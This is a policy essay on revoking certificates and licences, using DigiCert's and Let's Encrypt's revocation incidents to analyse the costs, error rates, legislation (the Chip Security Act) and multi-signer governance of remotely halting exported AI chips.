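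A fault at DigiCert affected 83,267 web certificates, according to *DigiCert*, the company's public report on the incident (Rowley, 2024). DigiCert filed its first notice of the fault early on 29 July 2024, but took about 20 hours to list the affected certificates and alert customers. Many customers didn't see the alert in time, and some thought the email was phishing. Most replaced certificates by hand, and even some who had automated the work couldn't finish within a day. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) that websites and services might be disrupted.

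### The customer that went to court

Alegeus Technologies, which runs employee-benefit portals for US companies, sued DigiCert for breach of contract, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. On 30 July, Alegeus asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a judge can issue after hearing only one side. DigiCert's lawyers say the judge granted the order about an hour later, before DigiCert could respond. The order barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for seven days or until a hearing, whichever came first.

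CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting of the industry body, summarises Alegeus's argument that revocation would lock people out of their healthcare accounts and expose Alegeus to penalties and lawsuits, that a week's delay would not harm DigiCert, and that the error was DigiCert's. The slides answer that customers have to accept a CA's right to revoke when the rules require it, and that somebody needs to explain to the court why those rules benefit the public. DigiCert's lawyers say that its contract already prohibited what Alegeus did, but that a court doesn't have to consult the contract before granting a temporary restraining order.

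The order protected one customer, but DigiCert soon extended the deadline for all of them. It had spent part of that day discussing critical infrastructure with customers and browser makers, and 51 minutes after the court's decision it allowed up to 120 hours. At first it meant to reserve the delay for exceptional circumstances, but so many customers claimed them that its staff couldn't assess the claims. On 1 August, DigiCert gave every customer who hadn't yet replaced their certificates until 3 August. It met that deadline. It also renewed Alegeus's certificates, and the two companies jointly asked the court to lift the order.

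DigiCert had reason to fear the browser makers as well as the court. Google had announced weeks earlier that Chrome would stop trusting another CA, Entrust, and many of Entrust's failures involved late revocations, as *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) points out. Chrome's representatives told DigiCert that they couldn't grant exceptions, but that this delay alone didn't warrant punishment.

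One participant in the public discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told the customers afterwards. That would have left no time for a lawsuit, but it would have taken many of the sites down without warning. An authority that revokes AI chips would also have to choose whether to warn its customers first, and they would have far more money at stake than most website owners.

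### An issuer that held back

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates, faced a much larger revocation in 2020. Domain owners can publish a record that says which CAs may issue certificates for their domain. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) describes a bug in how its software rechecked these records. If a request covered several domains that needed rechecking, the software checked one of them several times and skipped the rest. About 3 million certificates, or 2.6% of those in use, may have missed a check.

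In *Let's Encrypt*, a report on Mozilla's bug tracker, jaas asked browser makers on behalf of Let's Encrypt for an exemption from the revocation deadline. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, replied that it grants no exemptions, but that a certificate authority must decide for itself whether meeting the deadline would do more harm than missing it. Let's Encrypt revoked 1,711,396 certificates in time and left 1,336,893 unrevoked, most of which were still in use. The revoked certificates included the 445 most likely to be illegitimate, whose domain owners had a record forbidding Let's Encrypt to issue certificates when the problem was discovered.

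Let's Encrypt argued that mass revocation could make people less safe. Visitors who saw an error would search for a way around it, and the top search result at the time told Firefox users how to turn off revocation checks, which few would turn back on. Others would get used to clicking through warnings and might ignore a real attack later. The remaining certificates would expire within 90 days anyway, and Let's Encrypt kept revoking them as their owners replaced them. By 27 April about 327,000 were left, fewer than the 605,000 it had projected from expiry alone, and by 29 May there were none.

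Holding off on revocation seems to have been the right decision, but an AI chip authority would face a harder one. Neither DigiCert nor Let's Encrypt was dealing with stolen keys, so a few extra days or weeks carried little risk. If someone has copied a chip's key, each day of delay gives them another chance to use it to obtain a model.

### Why browsers accepted revoked certificates

A browser can download a list of revoked certificates or ask the certificate authority (CA) about a single certificate. Both methods work poorly at the scale of the web. A page may load content from many domains, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains that the browser may then have to wait for dozens of answers or abandon the attempt. The queries can also reveal to the CA which sites a person visits.

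If a browser opens a page even when its revocation query goes unanswered, revocation does little to stop attackers. An attacker who can intercept a visitor's connection to use a stolen key can usually block the query too. When the CA has revoked an honest site's certificate, the query is answered and visitors see the error. A browser could prevent the attack by refusing to open any page without an answer, but then a failure of the CA's status server would make every site that used it unreachable. A developer whose verifier can't reach Nvidia's status server likewise has to choose between accepting a GPU without an answer and rejecting it.

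### Certificates that expire within days

A browser can check a certificate's expiry date without sending a query, because the date is in the certificate. The CA/Browser Forum therefore voted in April 2025 to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates. All four browser makers that voted were in favour, as were 25 issuers, while five issuers abstained. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026 (Hicks, *47-Day TLS Certificates*), and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

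Some certificates already expire much sooner. Let's Encrypt offers 160-hour certificates to customers who opt in, according to its post *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. It will also shorten its standard certificates from 90 days to 45 over the next few years. Google's certificate service issues short-lived certificates too, according to Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. The 24-hour revocation rule exempts short-lived certificates because they soon expire anyway.

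If no browser checks for revocation, a thief can use a copied key until the certificate expires. As with chip licences, this takes half the lifetime on average, which is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, about 24 days for a 47-day one and 80 hours for a 160-hour one. Shorter lifetimes require more frequent renewal. A site that used each certificate to its last hour would renew about once a year at 398 days, eight times at 47 days and 55 times at 160 hours.

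Hardly anyone could do this by hand. Automated servers use a protocol called ACME to request a certificate and prove control of the domain. After the 2020 incident, Let's Encrypt set out to add a way to tell servers to renew early. The result, *ACME Renewal Information* (ARI), lets a server check when to renew. Let's Encrypt (2023) hoped it would spare engineers from replacing certificates in the middle of the night. After its own incident, DigiCert also promised to support ARI, though critics pointed out that this wouldn't help customers without automation.

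Let's Encrypt used the signal in May 2026, after finding that two of its intermediate certificates, which link newer root certificates to older ones, lacked a required field. According to *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026), Let's Encrypt replaced the intermediates, left the websites' own certificates valid, and signalled the affected servers to renew. Mozilla also requires a mass-revocation drill every year. In its latest drill, Let's Encrypt (2026) pretended to have missed a rule change and revoked certificates only in its test system. An authority over AI chips could hold similar drills, perhaps including a few working chips in each cluster, to test whether operators can replace a key in time.

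### When the issuer is down

Short certificate lifetimes make an outage at the certificate authority more dangerous. On 21 July 2025, Let's Encrypt could issue almost no certificates for nearly eight hours. *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025) traces the failure to an upgrade of the last of four domain-lookup servers, after which all four stopped answering queries about outside domains.

Existing certificates stayed valid, so the outage affected those who needed new ones. The database company MongoDB could not set up some new databases for its customers or restore their backups, as MongoDB's *LetsEncrypt API Outage causing Delayed Cluster Modifications* (2025) records. It switched to Google's certificates where it could.

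A server that tries to renew a 160-hour certificate halfway through its term has 80 hours left before it expires, ten times the length of this outage. A longer failure could still take sites down, so a contributor to *Using shortlived in Prod*, a discussion on Let's Encrypt's forum, advises having a second CA ready. Websites can do this because browsers trust many CAs, whereas an Nvidia GPU's identity certificate comes only from Nvidia. A licensing scheme could have a backup authority, but every chip would have to accept the backup's signatures from the start.

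### The price of a mistaken revocation

Suppose an authority wrongly halts $n$ AI chips that rent for $p$ dollars an hour. Their owner loses

$$n \times 24 \times p$$

dollars a day. Rents vary a good deal with the model and the contract, so the figures below assume a round $3 an hour, and a different price would change them in proportion. The batch is 100,000 chips that share one key, as a batch of older Android phones does.

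| Time out of use | One chip | Batch of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $72 | $7.2 million |
| 5 days | $360 | $36 million |
| 30 days | $2,160 | $216 million |
| 1 year | $26,280 | $2.6 billion |

DigiCert's customers needed up to five days to install replacement certificates they could download. If a chip's key is fixed in the silicon, the owner may have to wait for new chips, so the lower rows are more realistic for a batch of such chips.

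The formula assumes that every chip was rented out around the clock. It also ignores the electricity saved when chips sit idle, but this is a small correction, since a 1.1-kilowatt GPU uses about 26 kilowatt-hours a day, which would cost $2.64 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The estimate needs a bigger correction if the authority only revokes the chips' certificates, because the chips can still work for customers who don't ask for attestation. If a fifth of the batch's income came from customers who do ask for it, the owner would lose about $1.4 million a day until it replaced them.

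For a single chip, the lost rent is usually the smallest part of the damage. Suppose the chip is one of 20,000 in a training run, and that the run stops when it halts. The operator needs two hours to find the fault, bring in a spare and restart. The run resumes from its last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its progress, which was an hour old. All 20,000 chips have then lost three hours:

$$20{,}000 \times 3 \times \$3 = \$180{,}000,$$

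or 2,500 times the daily rent of the chip at fault.

The harm from revoking a batch also depends on how the manufacturer distributed it. If all 100,000 chips went to one customer, that customer could lose its whole cluster. If the manufacturer spread them evenly across 50 clusters of 20,000 chips, each cluster would lose 2,000 chips, probably more than it had spares for. All 50 training runs would stop, leaving a million chips idle at a cost of $72 million a day until the operators rearranged the work.

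Buyers would also consider the risk before their next purchase. A 1% yearly chance of losing a chip for 30 days costs about $22 a year, which few would notice. A 1% yearly chance of losing it for good, with two years of rent still to come, costs about $526 a year. A manufacturer that can repair a mistaken revocation therefore risks losing far fewer sales to cautious buyers. If a manufacturer with $100 billion in yearly chip sales lost 1% of them, it would lose $1 billion in revenue, as much as 139 days of lost rent on the whole batch. The possibility of revocation might deter some buyers however rarely the authority used it, and an estimate of lost rent would not include that effect.

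### More innocent chips than guilty ones

Even a good test for copied keys can accuse many honest owners if copied keys are rare. Take a million chips, 1,000 of which have had their keys copied. A test detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.95 = 950, \qquad 999{,}000 \times 0.001 = 999.$$

The authority now has a list of 1,949 chips, more than half of them uncompromised, and it has missed 50 copied keys. If only 100 keys had leaked, the same test would flag 95 compromised chips and about 1,000 uncompromised ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged chips would be compromised. Running the test every month could produce about 12,000 false alarms a year.

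A second test with the same error rates would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. Applied to the 1,949 flagged chips, it would confirm about 903 of those whose keys had been copied and wrongly confirm only one other. The authority would miss about 98 copied keys in all instead of 50, which seems acceptable for sparing 998 honest owners.

The two tests might well wrongly flag the same chips, though, since a repair like the one to some Hopper GPUs could make a chip fail both. If half of the 999 false alarms had a cause like this, about 500 uncompromised chips would fail both tests. A site visit by an inspector who looks up the repair history is a more reliable second check than another remote measurement of the same chip.

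### Remedies for owners

At an assumed $500 per chip, inspecting all 1,949 flagged chips would cost a little under $1 million. Revoking them all at once would cost the 999 innocent owners about $72,000 a day in rent, so the inspections would pay for themselves if those owners would otherwise have waited more than two weeks to get their chips back. If revocation also interrupted a few training runs, the inspections would pay for themselves much sooner. During the inspections, developers could refuse to send new models to the flagged chips but let them keep running the models they already have. This would limit what a clone can obtain and cost an honest owner much less than a halt.

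A warning period helps most when owners can replace what was revoked, as DigiCert's customers could by getting new certificates. A chip that can fetch fresh keys, as newer Android phones do, could recover in the same way. The owner of a chip with a permanent key can still save a checkpoint and move the work elsewhere. An authority can also reduce the damage by halting chips together. Halting the 999 innocent chips one at a time would cost about $180 million if each halt interrupted a run of 20,000 chips. Halting them all on the same announced day would interrupt each of the 50 runs only once and cost about $9 million, or less if the operators had saved their progress beforehand.

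A warning to legitimate holders also reaches anyone who has copied a key. Five days' notice did no harm when the fault was a missing underscore, but a thief could use that time to collect another set of model weights. When a key is known to have leaked, it would be safer to stop sensitive deliveries immediately and give notice only of the steps that would halt the chip.

Slowing the batch of 100,000 chips to half speed, instead of cutting them off, would reduce the loss from $7.2 million a day to about $3.6 million. In a training run, however, the other chips often have to wait for the slowest one, so the operator would probably remove a slowed chip altogether. A clone in another machine would also keep running at full speed while the honest owner's original was slowed. Reduced speed makes more sense for a chip whose licence has lapsed than for one whose key someone has copied.

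A manufacturer could replace 999 chips by keeping a reserve of 1,000 for every million in use. No manufacturer is likely to keep 100,000 spare accelerators in case a batch key leaks, and its other customers would be waiting for the same chips.

Money is easier to keep in reserve. Paying 999 owners $72 a day for two weeks would cost about $1 million, or $1 for each of the million chips. A single batch revocation that lasted 30 days would cost $216 for each of the million chips. Neither figure includes losses from interrupted training runs, so a fund would need either a larger levy or a limit on claims. It would also have to avoid paying owners who had sold their own keys, perhaps by making provisional payments and reclaiming them if an investigation found fraud.

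Who compensates the owners also affects how the authority makes revocation decisions. An authority that paid from its own budget would check its evidence more carefully, but it might also delay a justified revocation that would cost $7.2 million a day. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, held back from a required revocation mainly because of the disruption. A levy on all chip buyers would remove some of the pressure on the authority to delay, but it would make careful owners pay for careless ones. A manufacturer that gave every chip its own key could fairly ask for a much lower levy rate.

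## Who would decide to switch chips off

No government appears able to switch off an exported AI chip remotely, and the US Congress hasn't asked for that power. But Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters show that their chips haven't gone to China or other restricted countries. Foreign buyers may reasonably wonder whether a government that can locate a chip will later want to switch it off. The bill's wording is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it first appears.

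### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga followed with a House version. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a heavily revised text as an amendment to the House's defence bill, which the House Rules Committee published as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). If the text became law, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country Commerce names.

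The name suggests a circuit, but a visit from an auditor also counts. The amendment accepts:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site that the US government approved;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps them under its own secure control or another firm that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks in which a trusted server exchanges messages with the chip, using secure software or firmware;
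- anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", although they are not signed by the chips. Commerce can also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud provider might only have to account for its own chips in Ireland, while an unfamiliar company in Malaysia might have to pass location checks.

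Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise audits. An owner who knows the date can hide evidence or borrow chips to fill the gaps. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is good. Even a random count won't reveal missing GPUs that have been returned for the day. Commerce could fix this by requiring short-notice visits, which the wording allows.

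The amendment weakens the duty to report problems in the original bill, the US Congress's *Chip Security Act* (2025). It would let Commerce require companies to report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still in permitted hands, including when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. That could help owners like those whose repaired Hopper GPUs failed attestation even though nothing was wrong.

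| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What exporters must use | Location verification | Any accepted mechanism, including audits |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Further mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
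| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to "modify the functionality" of them | Nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch |

By July 2025, lawmakers had extended the deadline, as the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows. Rehman assumes that this was a response to industry pressure, though the draft doesn't identify who asked for the change. If the June text became law at the end of 2026, the first requirement would be due by the end of 2027. Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more years to require them, so some might not arrive until the end of 2030.

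The requirement takes effect when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, so it would apparently not cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its current foreign owner. Commerce could still check that chip's location and keep a record of who uses it.

### Whether the bill allows a kill switch

The June amendment doesn't require remote disabling. It provides that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality. Its two examples are a kill switch and *geofencing*, which makes a chip stop working outside an approved area.

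It doesn't forbid these mechanisms either. A law can leave an official free to do something without requiring it, and the same list provides that the amendment doesn't limit Commerce's other enforcement powers. A future Commerce Secretary might point out that the study of stronger mechanisms covers methods of preventing "unauthorized use". A chipmaker could answer that Congress removed the 2025 bill's study of ways to modify smuggled chips and changed the aim from hindering unauthorised use to detecting diversion. The chipmaker seems to have the better argument, but a court might have to settle the dispute. Congress could avoid it by writing that the Secretary "may not require" a kill switch.

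Reuters reported in May 2025 that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing them from booting (starting up) without a proper export licence. The chip would enforce export law on its owner, as in Petrie's designs. By November 2026 Foster was a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act and wrote that it was time "to get it across the finish line", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

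The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a newsletter item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that senators would add the act to their own defence bill despite significant opposition from the technology industry. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last key lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave his approval on 3 December.

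Eastland, who relied on unnamed sources, wrote that the act and two related bills had changed very little, which suggests the kill-switch wording remained. But negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so nobody outside the talks could confirm this. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as Congress has done every year for half a century. The Trump administration had given lawmakers feedback on the chip bills but had not endorsed them as of November.

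### The case for tracking

The sponsors' best argument is that the present system discovers smuggling too late. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military. Asianet Newsable reports that the bill responds partly to a House committee's findings about the use of Nvidia chips by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Even a simple location check might have exposed the Blackwell servers in Shanghai before a news report did, because it would have failed to place them in Malaysia.

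The sponsors also say that tracking could let honest buyers have more chips. Cotton argues in his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* that better security would let the United States keep expanding access to its technology. The amendment would require Commerce to report on whether exporters could send protected chips to more countries, but not to relax any rule. Buyers would therefore be subject to the checks immediately, but would get more chips only if a later government agreed.

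Tracking also can't stop Chinese developers from renting chips in overseas data centres. Scott complained about this at the December hearing (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A separate bill would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals.

### The objections of chipmakers and foreign buyers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, warns of mechanisms that are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A former congressman quotes the warning in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). A mandate would also put the same kind of mechanism on a very large number of chips before anyone had tried to break it on that scale. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that required location checks could create vulnerabilities in the systems that rely on the chips, including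 American allies' systems.

This objection was stronger against the 2025 bill. The June text accepts audits, doesn't direct Commerce to require new hardware for location checks, and limits the first requirement to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Commerce can also waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice, under certain conditions that include an undue burden on American competitiveness. Nvidia weakened the objection further by making tracking compulsory for some foreign cloud providers. But nobody has shown that such tracking can withstand an owner who has extracted a GPU's key, and the industry is right to be cautious about promising it.

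Nvidia's change of position on tracking is consistent with its opposition to kill switches. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, objected to permanent controls that users can't override. An attacker who took over Fleet Intelligence might learn the location and workload of many GPUs, but one who took over a kill switch could shut them down.

Chinese regulators have raised a similar fear. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful GPU made for the Chinese market. The regulator published no evidence, and Nvidia denied that there was a backdoor. But a buyer can't easily prove that a chip has no hidden control, and American lawmakers were openly discussing how to track chips and stop them from booting. Nvidia's GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia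 has signed, and a chip that was harmless on delivery could gain a licence check in a later update if the US government ordered one. A Chinese data centre could refuse updates to avoid this, but it would then miss security fixes.

Buyers in friendlier countries have reason to worry too, because American policy changes quickly. According to Townhall, the Biden administration wrote a rule that would have extended chip restrictions to countries around the world, and the Trump administration stopped enforcing it. The Standard reported that on 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Under a change like that, a Malaysian company loses its next order, and if its chips had a remote switch, it could also lose the ones it has already paid for.

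The former congressman writing in Townhall compares the new bills with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under ITAR, the weapons export rules that also cover missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts, and American satellite makers suffered. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

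Huawei's growth, however, is weak evidence against tracking. US rules had largely closed the Chinese market to Nvidia's best chips, so buyers there were responding to a ban rather than to location checks. The satellite comparison applies better to a kill switch. A buyer can tolerate an auditor who visits twice a year, but has a strong reason to pay more for a slower chip from another supplier if a foreign power could shut down a national data centre.

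### Who could hold the power

Suppose a later law did require chips that needed a current licence to run. Someone would have to decide which chips got one.

The manufacturer could act fastest. Nvidia has the sales records and receives data from its monitoring software, and it could stop signing licences within minutes of noticing something wrong. Petrie argues, however, that manufacturers have a conflict of interest, because they lose revenue whenever they find that a customer is a smuggler and have to cut it off.

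The Megaspeed affair shows how this could matter. Huang told the Senate he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. But that standard depends on how suspicious Nvidia chooses to be. Senators also questioned him about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The Korea Times reports that US intelligence had identified the woman as a Chinese spy, an allegation China's foreign ministry calls unfounded. Huang testified that he hadn't believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. Whether or not the allegation is true, a company that knows its customers personally is badly placed to judge them.

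A manufacturer with an off switch could also use it to make more money. It could refuse licences for second-hand chips so that buyers had to get new ones, or start charging for licence renewals. An owner who objected would have only the remedies in the sales contract, and might have to sue in another country.

The Commerce Department doesn't profit from chip sales, and it can combine company reports with customs records and intelligence. The June amendment would let it keep a record of every exported chip, its location and its user. It could probably act within days in an emergency. But its export bureau is short of staff, and renewing millions of licences would be much more work than approving a shipment. Some of its best evidence would be secret, which would make its decisions hard to challenge.

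The amendment provides no appeal for a foreign owner whose chip fails a check. It adopts the procedures of existing export-control law, which largely exempt Commerce's decisions from the usual rules for suing a federal agency. That may be tolerable for decisions about future shipments, but it is much harder to defend when an agency can shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. The most likely abuse is a government in tariff negotiations delaying renewals for the other country's data centres without announcing a sanction.

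If several regulators signed licences jointly, one government would find it harder to switch chips off alone, because the others could still issue a licence over its objection. Each regulator could bring evidence from its own customs service and inspect sites in its own region. Decisions would be slower when the regulators had to persuade each other, though they could approve routine renewals automatically.

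Washington might not accept being outvoted. According to Eastland, the Match Act, a bill in the same defence package, would give US officials a period to negotiate with key allies and then direct the administration to impose controls beyond US borders. An ally that expected joint signing to work the same way would have little reason to think its vote counted.

An international body could give a vote to countries that buy chips as well as those that make them. It would depend on member governments for intelligence and on its own inspectors to check sites. Choosing the members might be the hardest part. If only the countries in the chip supply chain belonged, a buyer in Brazil would see little difference between the body controlling the switch and the United States controlling it. If China belonged and could block decisions, the body could never stop the smuggling that the act's sponsors care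 about most. The body would also probably take months to decide a disputed case, and members could use its records to learn where their rivals' computing power was. But it could hear appeals from owners in any member country, which no national agency is set up to do.

None of these four would need to do every job. A sensible arrangement might have the manufacturer report evidence, a government investigate it, several signers decide on the licence and an independent panel hear the appeal. Nvidia could then report a suspicious customer without being the one to cut it off. A company could still hide evidence, so the investigators would need to inspect sites themselves.

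### Two signatures out of three

Petrie recommends multiple signers mainly as a defence against theft. They also limit what an honest signer can do under political pressure.

If a chip's licence needs signatures from any two of three regulators, A, B and C, somebody who steals A's key or bribes A still can't license a smuggled chip without B or C. If A tries to gain an advantage in trade talks by refusing to renew a Malaysian company's licences, B and C can renew them. But if A and B both refuse, C can't renew them alone, and the company's chips stop when their current licences run out. The same happens to every chip if A and B refuse everyone.

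Suppose each regulator has a 1% chance of losing control of its key, as in the earlier example, and a 10% chance of refusing to sign for political reasons in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance that at least two of the three refuse is

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 2.8\%.$$

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that block a licence | Chance of forged licences | Chance of a political block |
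|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

When a licence needs $k$ of $n$ signatures, forging it takes $k$ stolen keys and blocking it takes $n-k+1$ refusals. These two numbers add up to $n+1$, so with a fixed number of signers, anything that makes licences harder to forge makes them easier to block. Adding signers can make licences harder both to forge and to block. Under a three-of-five rule, forging a licence takes three stolen keys and blocking one takes three refusals. With the same probabilities, the chance of a political block falls to about 0.9%.

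These figures depend heavily on the signers being independent, and governments often aren't. If A would always follow B's lead, B alone controls the outcome under a two-of-three rule. A buyer should consider who the signers are before considering how many there are. Three US government agencies would offer good protection against a thief but almost none against a president. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands would be better, but they might all refuse to sign in a crisis over Taiwan.

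Buyers would be better protected if chips ran until two of the three regulators signed an order to stop. Two refusals would then keep a chip running instead of halting it. But a smuggler could block the order, as satellite pirates blocked deactivation messages for their cards, so the scheme would stop only chips whose owners let the order through. An authority that wants to stop hidden chips needs licences that expire, and it has to accept that any two signers could also turn off everyone else's chips by refusing to sign.

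A compromise is to require two signatures for a chip's first licence and only one for each renewal. All three signers would then have to refuse to cut off an existing owner. But a thief with one stolen key could keep already licensed chips running, including any that smugglers moved after the first licence. With the numbers above, the chance of a thief getting enough keys to renew a licence would rise from 0.03% to about 3%. This might be a fair trade-off for chips in countries with good inspections, but a poor one where inspectors can't visit.

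### Appeals before the licence runs out

An appeal does little for a chip owner if it takes longer than the licence lasts. Under weekly licences with one spare, a chip runs for at most 14 days after its owner is refused renewal. If the appeal takes 60 days, the chips sit idle for at least 46 days even if the owner wins. For 1,000 chips at the $3 an hour assumed earlier, that is about $3.3 million in lost rent.

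Courts would also find it harder to help a chip owner than in the DigiCert case, where the judge only had to forbid a revocation. The chips would stop when their licences expired, so a court would have to order the licensing authority to sign new ones, and courts are generally more reluctant to order an action than to forbid one. With joint signing, a court in A's country could compel only A, so the owner might have to win in two countries. The signers could avoid this by agreeing in advance to follow the decisions of one appeals panel.

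The panel could issue short interim licences while it considered a case, but a smuggler would then appeal every refusal to gain another two months of computing. To tell honest owners from smugglers, the panel could make an interim licence conditional on an inspection within a few days. An owner who still has the chips can show them to an inspector, while a smuggler who shipped them to another country can't easily bring them back in time. An inspection wouldn't clear an owner accused of renting chips to a forbidden customer, because the chips would be in place whether or not the accusation was true. The panel would need the site's customer records to decide such a case, and might let the chips run in the meantime if the owner suspended the disputed customer.

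If the evidence is secret, the authority could show it to a panel member with a security clearance and give the owner a summary. To respond, the owner would need to know at least which chips were in question and what they had supposedly done. If a government wouldn't share even that much, the panel could refuse to halt a chip based on that government's evidence, though the government could still stop selling the owner new chips.
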